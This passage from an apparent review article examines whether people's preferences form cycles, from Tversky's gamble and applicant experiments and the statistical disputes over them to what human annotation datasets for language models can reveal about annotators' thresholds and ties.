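Suppose stimulus A gives an impression of strength of 2, 4 or 9 with equal chances, B gives 1, 6 or 8, and C gives 3, 5 or 7. All three average 5. If the impressions are independent, A feels stronger than B in five of the nine possible combinations, B feels stronger than C in five, and C feels stronger than A in five, so the majority judgments form a cycle. Normal distributions cannot produce such a cycle, even with unequal spreads, because the stimulus with the higher average always feels stronger more than half the time.

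The second study, by Roger Shepard in 1964, found a much stronger cycle. Shepard synthesised tones that each contained ten components an octave apart. Listeners could identify a tone's note in the scale but not its octave. They heard the tones in pairs and said whether the pitch rose or fell. When the notes were close together, listeners judged the direction by the shorter route around the circle of twelve notes. They heard C sharp as higher than C, D as higher than C sharp, and so on up to B, and then heard C as higher than B.

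According to Burns (1981), Shepard's explanation was that listeners follow individual components and compare each with the nearest one in the other tone. If every component rises by more than half an octave, the nearest component in the second tone is lower, so listeners hear a fall.

This explanation involves no threshold and no second attribute. Under a threshold rule, the first attribute does not decide comparisons between close neighbours, but listeners judged the pitch of close neighbours most consistently. The tones C, E and G sharp are four semitones apart around the circle, so the shorter route makes E higher than C, G sharp higher than E, and C higher than G sharp. A threshold rule needs two small differences and one large one to produce a cycle, but these three differences are equal. Shepard's result shows that perception can be circular, but it is not evidence that people ignore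 small differences.

### Thresholds for images and text

Peirce and Jastrow could count errors because they knew when they had added a weight. Image compression researchers likewise know which version of an image is more distorted, because they control the compression. One dataset that *JPEG AIC2026* reviews contains 202 source images, each compressed at 39 levels. The paper also argues that comparing fine settings of an image encoder requires images separated by fractions of a JND, so it treats differences below the nominal threshold as real and measurable, as the smooth view predicts.

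The correctness or helpfulness of a text has no physical scale, but Thurstone's method does not need one. He used it to scale opinions about capital punishment from people's choices between statements. Researchers could scale helpfulness the same way, but "75% right" would then mean only that 75% of choices favoured the response with the higher score. Fitting a smooth model to those choices would give a just-noticeable difference whether or not annotators had a sharp threshold.

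Researchers have estimated a threshold for perceiving differences in the sentiment of text. *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition* (2017) asked annotators to choose the most and least positive phrases from sets of short phrases, and used their choices to score each phrase. It then plotted how often annotators agreed on which of two phrases was more positive against the difference between the phrases' scores, and derived a least perceptible difference of 0.069. That figure applies only to the study's scale, and judging the sentiment of a phrase is simpler than judging an answer.

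No comparable threshold appears to exist for correctness or helpfulness. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) estimates that detecting a one-point difference in average quality between two translation systems takes at least 10,000 human judgments, even from unbiased annotators. That figure is the amount of data needed to average out noise, not the smallest difference that one annotator can perceive.

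An experimenter could come closer to the method of Peirce and Jastrow by planting a known number of errors in otherwise identical responses. Each comparison would then have a correct answer, and the experimenter could measure how annotators' accuracy rises with the number of errors. But unlike grams, errors differ in seriousness, so the result would depend on which errors the experimenter chose.

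## Choice experiments: the cycles people show and the dispute over them

Perception experiments can show that people miss or discount small differences, but not that they then decide based on another attribute. Testing this requires choices between options that differ on at least two attributes. Tversky ran the best-known test in 1969. Psychologists still dispute what his results show about how many people really choose in cycles, and whether a threshold rule is the reason.

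### Tversky's gambles

Tversky used five gambles. Each paid a prize with some probability and otherwise paid nothing:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

He printed the prize on a card as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. People could therefore compare prizes exactly but had to judge chances by eye. He expected some of them to ignore the small difference in chance between neighbouring gambles and take the larger prize, but to take the better chance when choosing between a and e.

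In a preliminary session, eighteen Harvard undergraduates each chose three times between every pair of neighbours and three times between a and e. Tversky kept the eight who preferred the larger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs but preferred e to a. Someone who guessed every time would have about a 16% chance of meeting this criterion, so if all eighteen had guessed, about three would have been kept.

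The eight people returned once a week for five weeks and chose from each of the ten pairs 20 times in all. Tversky mixed in choices between other gambles so that people would not remember their earlier answers, and he let them play one of their chosen gambles for real money. The table shows how often one participant chose the gamble on the left over the gamble at the top:

| | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
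| a | 75% | 70% | 45% | 15% |
| b | | 85% | 65% | 40% |
| c | | | 80% | 60% |
| d | | | | 85% |

This person usually chose the larger prize when the gambles were adjacent, but chose gamble e over gamble a 85% of the time. The majority choices form several cycles, such as a over c, c over e, and e over a.

Six of the eight people violated weak stochastic transitivity, and every violation was in the direction the threshold rule predicts, which guessing would not explain. Tversky's statistical test rejected weak stochastic transitivity for five of the six.

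In an interview afterwards, one participant described the rule almost exactly. He said he took the higher payoff when the difference between the gambles was small and the higher probability when it was big. Tversky asked him whether this could make his choices intransitive, and he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure." When Tversky explained transitivity to the participants, they were almost certain that their preferences satisfied it.

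Tversky also tested how much the spacing of the gambles matters. He gave 36 other undergraduates three sets of gambles and counted how many met the criterion from the preliminary session:

| Set | Difference in chance between neighbours | Difference in prize between neighbours | People who met the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (the original gambles) | 1/24 | $0.25 | 13 of 36 |
| II | 2/24 | $0.25 | 6 of 36 |
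| III | 1/24 | $0.10 | 8 of 36 |

The result for Set II fits a threshold rule, because doubling the difference in the chance of winning should put more neighbouring pairs above people's thresholds. The result for Set III fits less well. Its chances of winning are the same as in Set I, and under a strict priority rule the larger prize decides a close comparison however small its advantage, so the two sets should have given the same result. The drop from 13 people to 8 suggests that the size of the prize difference also mattered, although a change of five people could be random variation.

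### Choosing between applicants

Tversky's other experiment is closer to what annotators do. He asked 36 undergraduates which of two hypothetical applicants they would admit to a college. A chart showed each applicant's percentile rank in intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility.

The instructions told participants that intellectual ability "would be the most important factor in your decision," but that the other factors had some value and the scores might not be perfectly reliable. An annotation guideline that puts correctness before clarity and warns that errors are hard to verify would give annotators much the same advice. The experiment therefore shows how people choose when given a priority and a reason to distrust small differences, not how they would choose unprompted.

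In the first session, participants compared every pair from a set of ten applicants. Applicants with higher intellectual ability always ranked lower on the other two attributes. Fifteen of the 36 participants mostly chose the applicant with lower intellectual ability when the two were close on it, and mostly chose the one with higher ability when they were far apart. In earlier pilot studies, where people took part in groups and saw only two attributes, a considerably smaller share chose this way.

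Tversky used these choices to estimate each person's threshold, which for one participant was 9 percentile points. He then made four new sets of five applicants and gave each person the set that suited their threshold. Neighbours in the set differed by less than the threshold, applicants two steps apart differed by exactly the threshold, and the rest differed by more. About two weeks later, each of the fifteen people chose three times from every pair. Adding up Tversky's counts for all of them gives a steady decline:

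| Steps apart | Choices of the applicant with lower intellectual ability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 78% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 18% |
| 4 | 4% |

Cyclic triads made up 30.7% of all triads. Tversky calculated that the best-fitting rates under weak stochastic transitivity would give 19.9%, and that the threshold rule would give 30.2%. The rule also predicted the share of cycles better for 11 of the 15 people. With only three choices per pair, though, the data are weak evidence about any one person.

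None of the participants had noticed that their preferences were intransitive, and a few denied it and asked to see the record. One said there must have been a mistake, but called the rule "a reasonable way to make choices" after hearing it explained.

### The statistical objection

Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne argued in 1985 that Tversky's test for the gambles was invalid. Tversky had measured how much worse the rates fit the data when they had to satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, and compared the result with a chi-square distribution. That comparison is valid when a hypothesis fixes some quantities at exact values. Weak stochastic transitivity only requires certain rates to be on one side of 50%, so the best-fitting rates often lie on the boundary of what it allows, where the chi-square distribution doesn't apply. With a corrected distribution, Iverson and Falmagne found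 a significant violation for only one of the eight people.

Few researchers took note of the correction. Regenwetter and colleagues found fewer than 25 citations of it over 20 years, compared with more than 600 of Tversky's paper.

The correction has turned out to be too cautious. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, applied more accurate methods to Tversky's data and found significant violations for three of the eight participants. They also report a 2014 analysis by Daniel Cavagnaro and Clintin Davis-Stober, who used Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two models. They compared weak stochastic transitivity with a model that lets every pair have any choice rate, and found strong evidence against transitivity for six of the eight.

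The counts of three and six are compatible. A significance test rejects the transitive hypothesis only if the data would be very unlikely under it, whereas a Bayes factor can favour a rival hypothesis even when the transitive one remains possible. Participants whose rates fall just outside the permitted region can therefore pass one test and fail the other.

### Switching between rankings

Regenwetter and colleagues raised the more fundamental objection that Tversky's participants, like the academic choosing a meeting place, might have been switching between transitive rankings. Regenwetter's group therefore tested a mixture model, in which every choice comes from a strict ranking, but the ranking may change from one choice to the next.

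The triangle inequality follows directly from this model. Three options have six possible rankings. Let q(ABC) be the probability that a person is using the ranking with A first, B second and C third, and likewise for the others. The choice rates are then:

- P(A over B) = q(ABC) + q(ACB) + q(CAB)
- P(B over C) = q(ABC) + q(BAC) + q(BCA)
- P(A over C) = q(ABC) + q(ACB) + q(BAC)

Adding the first two lines and subtracting the third leaves:

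P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) = q(ABC) + q(BCA) + q(CAB)

The right-hand side is the total probability of three of the six rankings, so it cannot exceed 1. It equals 1 only when the person uses just those three, ABC, BCA and CAB, which are the rankings of Condorcet's three voters.

With five or fewer options, the converse also holds, so some mixture of rankings can produce any rates that satisfy every triangle inequality. Tversky's five gambles give 20 inequalities, so checking all 20 is a complete test of the mixture model for his data.

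The participant in the table above broke six of these inequalities. For a, c and e, for example, the sum is 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15. But each rate comes from only 20 choices and could easily be off by ten percentage points. Regenwetter and colleagues calculated that a person who satisfied the inequalities could produce violations at least this large by chance about a third of the time. Six of the eight participants broke at least one inequality, but only one did so significantly.

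Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. Each student chose 20 times from each pair in three sets of gambles. The first set was Tversky's, with prizes raised to between $22.40 and $28.00. The second had cash gambles with equal expected values, and the third offered prizes such as movie rentals and paperback books. Only one student significantly violated the triangle inequality, in both cash sets, and two violations in 54 tests are no more than one would expect by chance.

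Switching between rankings could explain most of the data, but these results do not establish that it does. Regenwetter and colleagues checked the sensitivity of their test with 1,000 sets of choice rates drawn at random from outside the mixture model, and the test rejected 77% of them. But a threshold rule with noisy perception does not produce random rates. When neighbouring options are only one just noticeable difference apart, the rule's rates can satisfy the triangle inequality, as the previous section showed, so a person could follow the rule and still pass the test.

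Because the mixture model allows a person to switch between any rankings, it also does not explain why Tversky's participants cycled in only one direction, or why their preference for the larger prize faded as the gambles grew further apart.

### Separating errors from preferences

Michael Birnbaum objected to both methods because they use choice rates, which can hide the pattern of an individual's choices. He prefers to ask people the same questions twice and see which patterns they repeat. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, analysed such data with what they call a true-and-error model. In this model, each person has a true preference on every pair, and these preferences may or may not be transitive. Each answer has some chance of misreporting the true preference.

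Suppose the error rate on a pair is e, and the share of people who truly prefer A to B is p. Someone who gives different answers on the two occasions must have made exactly one error, whichever option they prefer. The share of people who change their answer is therefore:

P(answers differ) = 2e(1 − e)

If 32% of people change their answer, e is 0.2. The share who choose A both times then gives p:

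P(A both times) = p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²

If people choose against their true preference 20% of the time and 34% of them choose A both times, the model estimates that half truly prefer A. If only 4% choose A both times, it estimates that nobody does. For three pairs, the model estimates how many people truly hold each of the eight possible preference patterns, two of which are cycles.

Having people make the same choices twice distinguishes truly cyclic preferences from cycles caused by error. At an error rate of 10%, a person with truly cyclic preferences has a 53% chance of giving the same cycle both times, compared with less than 1% for a person with a fixed ranking.

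Birnbaum and Gutierrez gave Tversky's gambles to more than 1,400 people, who each saw every pair twice. Some saw the chances as numbers, some as pie charts, and some as both. The table shows the estimated share of people with a true cycle among gambles a, c and e:

| Participants | Chances shown as | People | Estimated share with a true cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, prizes of about $5 | Numbers | 417 | 5% |
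| Students, prizes of about $500 | Numbers | 327 | 1% |
| Students | Pie charts and numbers | 161 | 1.8% |
| People recruited online | Pie charts and numbers | 139 | 1.1% |
| Students | Pie charts only | 160 | 5.8% |
| People recruited online | Pie charts only | 201 | 5.8% |

The 5% in the top row combines 3% who cycled in the predicted direction and 2% who cycled in the opposite direction. A threshold on the chance of winning cannot explain the opposite cycles. With pie charts alone, nearly all the estimated cycles ran in the predicted direction. Annotators who compare the correctness of two answers usually have no printed score, so their task may be closer to the pie-chart-only version.

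Most people in these experiments preferred the better chance in every pair. They could still have been using a threshold rule, because someone with a very small threshold would make the same choices. Birnbaum (2010), in *Testing lexicographic semiorders as models of decision making*, therefore tested consequences of the rule that do not depend on finding a cycle.

Birnbaum asked 153 students to choose between a risky gamble that paid $95 or $5 and a safer one that paid $55 or $20. Both gambles had the same chance of paying their larger amount, so under a threshold rule that chance should not have affected the choice. But 83% of the students chose the safer gamble when the chance was 1%, and only 17% did when it was 99%.

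He also tested whether small advantages add up. In one set of choices, he improved the risky gamble by raising its larger prize, the chance of winning that prize, or both. After either change alone, more than 80% of people still preferred the safe gamble, but after both, 65% preferred the risky one. A strict priority rule considers attributes one at a time, so it cannot combine two advantages.

Birnbaum also looked for cycles among three new gambles: a 70% chance of $100, a 78% chance of $50 and an 85% chance of $25. Of 266 students, 18 gave the predicted cycle in one version of the test and 9 gave it in another, but nobody gave it in both. A person would need a threshold between 8 and 15 percentage points to cycle on these gambles, and Birnbaum acknowledges that the design of such a test depends on the assumed threshold.

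His evidence against a strict priority rule for gambles is strong, but it carries over less surely to other choices. The value of a prize depends on the chance of winning it, so it makes sense that people consider the two together. Annotators may not combine correctness and clarity in the same way.

### Weighing differences instead of ranking attributes

Cycles do not require a priority rule, because Tversky's additive difference model can also produce them. For example, suppose a person weighs both attributes in every choice and gives the following weights to differences between the five gambles:

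| Steps apart | Weight of the larger prize | Weight of the better chance | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 | Larger prize |
| 2 | 4 | 3.5 | Larger prize |
| 3 | 5 | 5.5 | Better chance |
| 4 | 6 | 7.5 | Better chance |

This person prefers a to b, which is one step away, and b to d, which is two steps away. But a and d are three steps apart, so the person prefers d to a.

Ranyard and colleagues compared this explanation with a threshold rule, using data from Tversky's experiment and four replications by Montgomery (1977), Kalenscher and colleagues (2010), Regenwetter and colleagues, and Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober. All five studies used Tversky's gambles, with the prizes adjusted for currency and inflation, and people chose at least ten times from each pair. The studies began with 116 people, but Tversky and Montgomery dropped 26 after a pretest, leaving data for 90.

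Their simplified additive difference model has two parameters. The advantage of the larger prize over the better chance is a straight line in the number of steps between the gambles, and a logistic function turns that advantage into a choice probability:

P(larger prize) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₀ + a₁ × steps)))

If the line crosses zero between one step and four steps, the majority choices form a cycle. The rival threshold model has one choice probability for differences below the threshold and another for differences above it. This model is looser than Tversky's rule because it lets people choose inconsistently on both sides of the threshold.

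The table shows how the models fit the participant whose choices appear above. For this person, Ranyard and colleagues estimated a₀ at 2.52 and a₁ at −0.98, so the line crosses zero at about 2.6 steps. The last column applies the previous section's threshold rule with noisy perception, using a threshold of 2.6 steps and a noise standard deviation of 1.6 steps.

| Steps apart | Observed choices of the larger prize | Additive difference model | Threshold model | Threshold with noisy perception |
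|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 82% | 74% | 84% |
| 2 | 65% | 64% | 74% | 65% |
| 3 | 43% | 40% | 33% | 40% |
| 4 | 15% | 20% | 33% | 19% |

The observed rates fall gradually, as the additive difference model predicts, and not in a single step. Ranyard and colleagues found the same for most people who cycled. They fitted the models to each person separately, with likelihood-ratio tests and again with Bayes factors:

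| Best model for the person | Likelihood-ratio tests | Bayes factors |
|---|---|---|
| Additive difference, with cycles | 23 | 31 |
| Threshold, with cycles | 2 | 4 |
| One of these two, but too close to call | 9 | 6 |
| Additive difference or threshold, without cycles | 11 | 14 |
| The same choice probability for every pair | 24 | 26 |
| A separate choice probability for every pair | 21 | 9 |
| Total | 90 | 90 |

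A model with cycles was the best for 34 of the 90 people by one method and 41 by the other. Ranyard and colleagues also compared these models with weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture model. For 26 people, the model with the most support violated both the triangle inequality and weak stochastic transitivity, so switching between rankings explains their choices poorly. For another 15, it violated only weak stochastic transitivity, so a mixture of rankings could still explain their choices.

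The strongest evidence that these cycles are real is that they are predictable, since random errors would not carry over from one set of choices to the next. In four of the studies, Ranyard and colleagues used one set of a person's choices to predict whether that person would cycle in another. By the likelihood-ratio tests, 19 of the 29 people they expected to cycle did so, compared with 4 of the 31 they did not expect to cycle.

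The evidence against a threshold is weaker than the count of 23 to 2 suggests, because the Bayes factors depend on prior assumptions about which parameter values are plausible. When people without cycles are included, the additive difference model was best for 44 people and the threshold model for 11 under the original assumptions. When Ranyard and colleagues changed the assumptions for the threshold model, the counts became 34 and 23.

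Noise makes the two explanations even harder to tell apart. A person who applies a threshold to an uncertain impression of the difference will also switch gradually, and the table shows that such a rule fits this participant about as well as the additive difference model does. Ranyard and colleagues did not test this noisy threshold rule. They note that two of the five studies also recorded evidence of how people made their decisions. That evidence showed that people compared the gambles one attribute at a time, but it did not show whether they weighed the differences or applied a threshold, except for one person who described weighing them.

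The distinction matters less to anyone who has to learn from the choices than it does to psychologists. Both rules produce the same cycles in the same direction on these gambles, and giving each gamble a single score cannot reproduce those cycles.

### Cycles with another cause

People can also cycle without discounting small differences. David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna reported such cycles in 2018, using lotteries that exploit a paradox about the chance of winning. Birnbaum gives a simple example of the mechanism. Each of three lotteries has three equally likely prizes:

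| Lottery | Best prize | Middle prize | Worst prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $80 | $40 | $30 |
| B | $70 | $60 | $20 |
| C | $90 | $50 | $10 |

Suppose a person compares the lotteries' best prizes, then their middle prizes, then their worst, and chooses the lottery that wins more of these comparisons. A beats B on the best and worst prizes, B beats C on the middle and worst, and C beats A on the best and middle. The person ignores the size of each difference, so $10 counts as much as $20.

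These cycles cannot be attributed to a threshold rule. In 2020, Birnbaum reanalysed Butler and Pogrebna's data with his true-and-error model, which can test for any true cycle, whatever rule produced it.

### How many people cycle

Estimates for Tversky's gambles range from about 1% of people to more than 40%, depending mainly on what counts as a cycle:

| Measure | Participants | Share |
|---|---|---|
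| Tversky's preliminary criterion | Tversky's two groups and two replications | 33% to 44% |
| The same criterion | Birnbaum and Gutierrez, chances as numbers | 8% to 9% |
| The same criterion | Birnbaum and Gutierrez, pie charts only | 17% of students, 27% of people recruited online |
| Best-fitting model has a majority cycle | Ranyard and colleagues, the three studies without a pretest | 31% or 40%, depending on the method |
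| True cycle in the true-and-error model | Birnbaum and Gutierrez, all groups | 1% to 6% |
| Significant violation of the triangle inequality | Regenwetter and colleagues, Tversky's gambles | 1 of 18 people |

Tversky's criterion is the least reliable of these measures, because people can meet it by guessing. The true-and-error model is much stricter. The participant from Tversky's study in the table above chose a over c 70% of the time, c over e 60% of the time, and e over a 85% of the time. If those choices were independent, this person would make all three choices in the cycle 36% of the time, and do so twice in a row only 13% of the time. In a survey that asked each question twice, they would usually look like someone making errors.

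Birnbaum and Gutierrez partly addressed this problem by allowing less reliable people a higher error rate in one of their groups, and still estimated that only 3% had true cycles. Some of the remaining gap probably comes from how they displayed the gambles. They suspected that people could compare two pie charts more precisely side by side on a screen than on Tversky's separate cards.

The 31% to 40% figure is the best estimate of how many people have a majority cycle, because it comes from 77 unselected people who answered each question at least a dozen times. It applies only to gambles that Tversky designed to produce cycles, where the chances of winning neighbouring gambles differ by about four percentage points and a better chance always comes with a smaller prize. His spacing test suggests that even a modest change to that design would lower the figure.

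## What annotation data for language models show

Tversky found cycles by choosing gambles that were likely to produce them and having each person compare every pair many times. Developers collect annotation data for other purposes, and their datasets rarely contain enough comparisons by one person to form a triad. No published study appears to have shown threshold-driven cycles in individual annotators comparing language model answers. The available evidence concerns separate parts of the rule, such as whether annotators disregard small differences.

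### What each data format can reveal

A dataset can show a cycle in one person's preferences only if it has at least three responses to the same prompt and that person's choice on every pair. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference dataset has only two responses per prompt, and each Chatbot Arena vote also compares only two. Researchers can look for cycles among the chatbots, but different visitors judged each pair on different prompts, so any cycle could result from pooling their votes.

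Datasets with more responses per prompt often contain rankings or scores, which are transitive by construction. An annotator who gives three responses 80, 60 and 55 points has put them in order, even if they would have chosen differently in separate comparisons.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position* that widely used datasets rarely have the same person rate the same output twice. Without repeated ratings, it is hard to tell a real preference cycle from a rating mistake.

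*JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an exception. The researchers recruited 51 lawyers to judge answers to 30 legal tasks. For each task, a language model wrote outputs at three intended levels of quality: intermediate, good and excellent. Each lawyer assigned to compare the outputs judged all three pairs in random order, with no ties allowed. The 1,530 judgments form 510 complete triads, each from one person. The paper does not report how many of these are cycles, but the data are public, so other researchers could count them.

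Another dataset has far more comparisons per person, but the items compared are Chinese paintings. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 experts each judged 612 pairs drawn from 50 paintings. They gave separate verdicts on brush technique, coloration, composition, artistic conception and overall quality, and could call a tie on any of them.

| Format | Example | Can one person's cycle appear? |
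|---|---|---|
| Two responses per prompt | HelpSteer3-Preference, Chatbot Arena | No, because there is no triad |
| A ranked list of responses | Rankings of four responses | No, because a list is transitive |
| A score for each item | The datasets that Ghafouri and colleagues analysed | No, because scores are transitive |
| Every pair of three responses | Yang and colleagues | Yes |
| About half of all pairs of 50 items | Zhao and colleagues | Yes, but the items are paintings |

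### Priority among attributes

Some annotation guidelines come close to stating a threshold rule. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early language model trained on human feedback, includes part of the instructions given to labellers for final evaluations. In most cases, labellers were to favour the more truthful and harmless output, even if another was more helpful. But if one output was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, they were to favour that one, unless the task was in a high-stakes area such as medical advice.

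These instructions can produce a cycle. Suppose three responses answer a low-stakes question, and a labeller regards one small error as a slight difference in truthfulness but two as more than slight:

| Response | Small errors | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | Basic |
| B | 1 | Much more helpful than A |
| C | 2 | Much more helpful than B |

Under the instructions, the labeller should prefer B to A and C to B, because each is much more helpful than the one before and only slightly less truthful. But the labeller should prefer A to C, because a difference of two errors is no longer slight. Unlike Tversky's rule, the instructions let the second attribute, helpfulness, decide only when the difference in it is large. The cycle has the same cause under both, because small differences that are ignored in each comparison add up to one that is large enough to count.

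The guidelines show what OpenAI asked labellers to do, but they don't show whether labellers followed the instructions. In Tversky's experiment with college applicants, fewer than half the participants followed a threshold rule despite similar instructions. InstructGPT's labellers scored or ranked the outputs for a prompt together, so their labels could not have contained a cycle.

Researchers sometimes impose a priority themselves. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2026) compares mathematical proofs by language models on qualities such as conciseness and simplicity, but only when both proofs are correct. Putting correctness first cannot cause a cycle, because it sorts proofs into just two grades, correct and incorrect.

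Petrov and colleagues' results also suggest that language model outputs can have the conflicting attributes that a cycle requires. When they dropped the correctness requirement, the five most accurate models' ratings fell in 18 of 20 cases, and the other eight models' ratings rose in 26 of 32. The incorrect proofs were often simple, high-level arguments, which made weaker models look better on the other qualities. An annotator who overlooked small errors could therefore encounter triads in which the less correct proof is easier to read. But most of these ratings came from comparisons by a language model, and they do not show how often such triads occur.

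### Ties and small differences

If annotators disregard small differences on an attribute, they should declare ties when asked about that attribute alone. In a study by Petrov and colleagues, three of the paper's authors and an outside mathematician compared pairs of proofs on five qualities, with ties allowed on each: conciseness, computational ease, cognitive simplicity, insightfulness and elegance. When two proofs were similar on a quality, two annotators working independently often both recorded a tie. Petrov and colleagues conclude that ties mostly reflected similarity between the proofs rather than indecision.

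This is direct evidence that people comparing language model outputs treat some differences as negligible. It does not show how large a difference must be to count, because nobody varied the differences systematically. It also does not show whether annotators who see a tie on simplicity then choose by elegance, because they judged each quality separately and never made an overall choice.

The annotators also noticed different things. Petrov and colleagues scored the agreement between two verdicts as 100% if they were the same, 50% if only one was a tie, and 0% if they were opposite preferences. Average agreement was above 80% on four of the qualities but only 58% on conciseness, close to the 50% that two people would reach if they guessed at random and never chose a tie. The annotators explained that proofs were wordy in different ways, and that their verdicts depended on which redundant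 parts they focused on. Different people applying a threshold rule that compares conciseness first could therefore get different cycles from the same responses.

Petrov and colleagues built an explicit threshold into their automatic measure of conciseness. A language model shortens each proof as far as it can without changing the argument, and the proof's score is its original word count divided by its shortened word count. Two proofs count as equally concise if their scores differ by no more than 10% of the larger score.

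Three proofs with ratios of 1.50, 1.62 and 1.75 show the effect. Neighbouring ratios differ by about 7%, so they count as ties, but the first and last differ by 14%, so the first wins. This is a semiorder, and breaking its ties with a second quality could create cycles. Petrov and colleagues avoid this by counting a tie as half a win for each side and rating models on each quality separately.

The painting experts declared ties at rates ranging from 0% to 25.7%, although each made 3,060 judgments, not counting repeats. An expert who never declares a tie may see a difference in every pair, or may prefer not to use that option. Tie rates therefore reflect how people use the response scale as well as what they can tell apart. Zhao and colleagues also found that experts who declared more ties agreed less with the group, and suggest that excessive ties hide real differences in quality.

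### Intransitive judgments of paintings

In the painting data, individual experts' preferences violated transitivity in 0.10% to 4.47% of triads, compared with an expected 25% for random guessing without ties.

Repeated comparisons help to show whether ordinary errors could explain these rates. Each expert judged 30 pairs a second time, and gave the same answer between 78.3% and 93.3% of the time. For an expert with a fixed ranking and the same error rate on every pair, the earlier formulas make the cycle rate half the rate of changed answers:

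| | Most consistent expert | Least consistent expert |
|---|---|---|
| Changed answers | 6.7% | 21.7% |
| Cycles expected from errors alone | 3.4% | 10.9% |

This reference's calculation is approximate, because it ignores ties and assumes errors are equally likely on every pair. People err more on close pairs, which makes cycles rarer than calculated. Errors could still account for the observed rates of at most 4.47%, so those rates give no reason to suspect a threshold rule.

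These results do not rule out a threshold-based priority rule either. Four of the five verdicts each concerned a single dimension, on which a threshold alone produces intransitive ties but no cycle of strict preferences. A rule that moves from one dimension to another could affect only the verdict on overall quality, and the published range does not separate that verdict from the rest or show how Zhao and colleagues treated triads with ties. If an expert ties A with B and B with C but prefers A to C, a strict check would count this as a violation, even though a semiorder predicts it.

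### Length and close comparisons

The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study had to choose between outputs even when they saw no difference. They were instructed to follow a slight preference, "even if it feels like a coin toss." Lawyers using a threshold rule would decide such cases on another attribute. Length is an obvious candidate because it is easy to see which output is longer.

In the original comparisons, lawyers chose the output of higher intended quality 66.9% of the time. That output was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons, so they cannot separate length from quality. Yang and colleagues therefore ran a follow-up in which 12 of the lawyers made 300 new judgments on pairs they had already judged. The excellent output stayed the same, but a language model had rewritten the weaker one to make it longer.

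If quality comes first and length only breaks near-ties, reversing the lengths should matter most when the quality levels are close. The opposite happened:

| Comparison | Chose excellent output before | After reversing the lengths | Drop, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and good | 64.2% | 45.0% | 19.2 |
| Excellent and intermediate | 74.4% | 42.8% | 31.7 |

The drop was larger where the outputs differed more in quality. This does not refute a threshold rule, because the length reversal was also larger in that comparison. An excellent output was typically twice as long as an intermediate one but only 38% longer than a good one, and the rewriting reversed which output was longer but kept the gap in words the same. The 95% confidence intervals for the two drops also overlap widely (4 to 34 points and 15 to 47 points).

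A simple model by Yang and colleagues makes the comparison fairer. It assumes that length helps the excellent output before the reversal as much as it hurts it afterwards, and that everything else stays the same:

- Share choosing the excellent output before = 50% + Q + L
- Share choosing the excellent output after = 50% + Q − L

L is the part of the preference associated with length, and Q is the rest. For excellent against intermediate, L is 15.8 points and Q is 8.6, so length accounts for 65% of the advantage over an even split. For excellent against good, L is 9.6 and Q is 4.6, which puts length's share at 68%. If the lawyers followed a strict threshold rule with quality first, length's share would be much larger in the closer comparison. The nearly equal shares fit better with lawyers weighing length and quality together in every choice, though the estimates are rough because there were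 only 12 lawyers.

The model also cannot show whether preferring longer outputs is a bias, because a longer legal answer may cover more relevant points, and the rewriting may have changed the answer's quality as well as its length.

Yang and colleagues also checked whether the size of the length gap mattered in the original data:

| Difference in length, in words | Chose the higher-quality output |
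|---|---|
| 3 to 337 | 64.0% |
| 337 to 595 | 67.1% |
| 596 to 961 | 70.7% |
| 962 to 3,171 | 65.7% |

There is no clear trend. The lawyers may have noticed which output was longer and paid little attention to how much longer, or they may have ignored small differences in length and judged on quality instead. The figures fit both explanations because length and quality nearly always favoured the same output.

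That agreement between attributes also makes the original triads unlikely to contain cycles. The prompt for the outputs raised or lowered six qualities together, including precision, completeness and clarity, so the excellent output was meant to be best on all six. A cycle would require a conflicting attribute, such as brevity. A lawyer who put quality first but chose the shorter output when quality was close might choose intermediate over good, good over excellent, and excellent over intermediate.

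Random error alone would produce many cycles in these data. If the lawyers erred independently on the 33% of comparisons in which they chose the lower-quality output, about 22% of triads would be cyclic, or 113 of the 510. This is the reference's own estimate, and it may be too high, because a lawyer who consistently prefers shorter outputs has a transitive ranking but counts as wrong whenever the shorter output is the lower-quality one. Since error could produce so many cycles, even a large number would be weak evidence for a threshold rule unless most ran in the direction the rule predicts.

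### Why inconsistent ratings are not cycles

Other evidence shows that annotators often contradict themselves, which is a different problem. Ghafouri and colleagues analysed scores on a 100-point scale from two datasets, PRISM (ratings of language model responses) and PluriHarms (ratings of how harmful prompts are). They used a language model's numerical representations of text to find similar items rated by the same person, and called two ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points.

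| Dataset | Similar pairs | Inconsistent pairs | Rate for the median annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 19.9% | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 35.7% | 36.7% |

The inconsistency rate in PRISM depends heavily on how it is measured. The typical annotator was inconsistent on more than half of their similar pairs, but the rate across all such pairs was much lower because annotators with many of them were more consistent than those with few.

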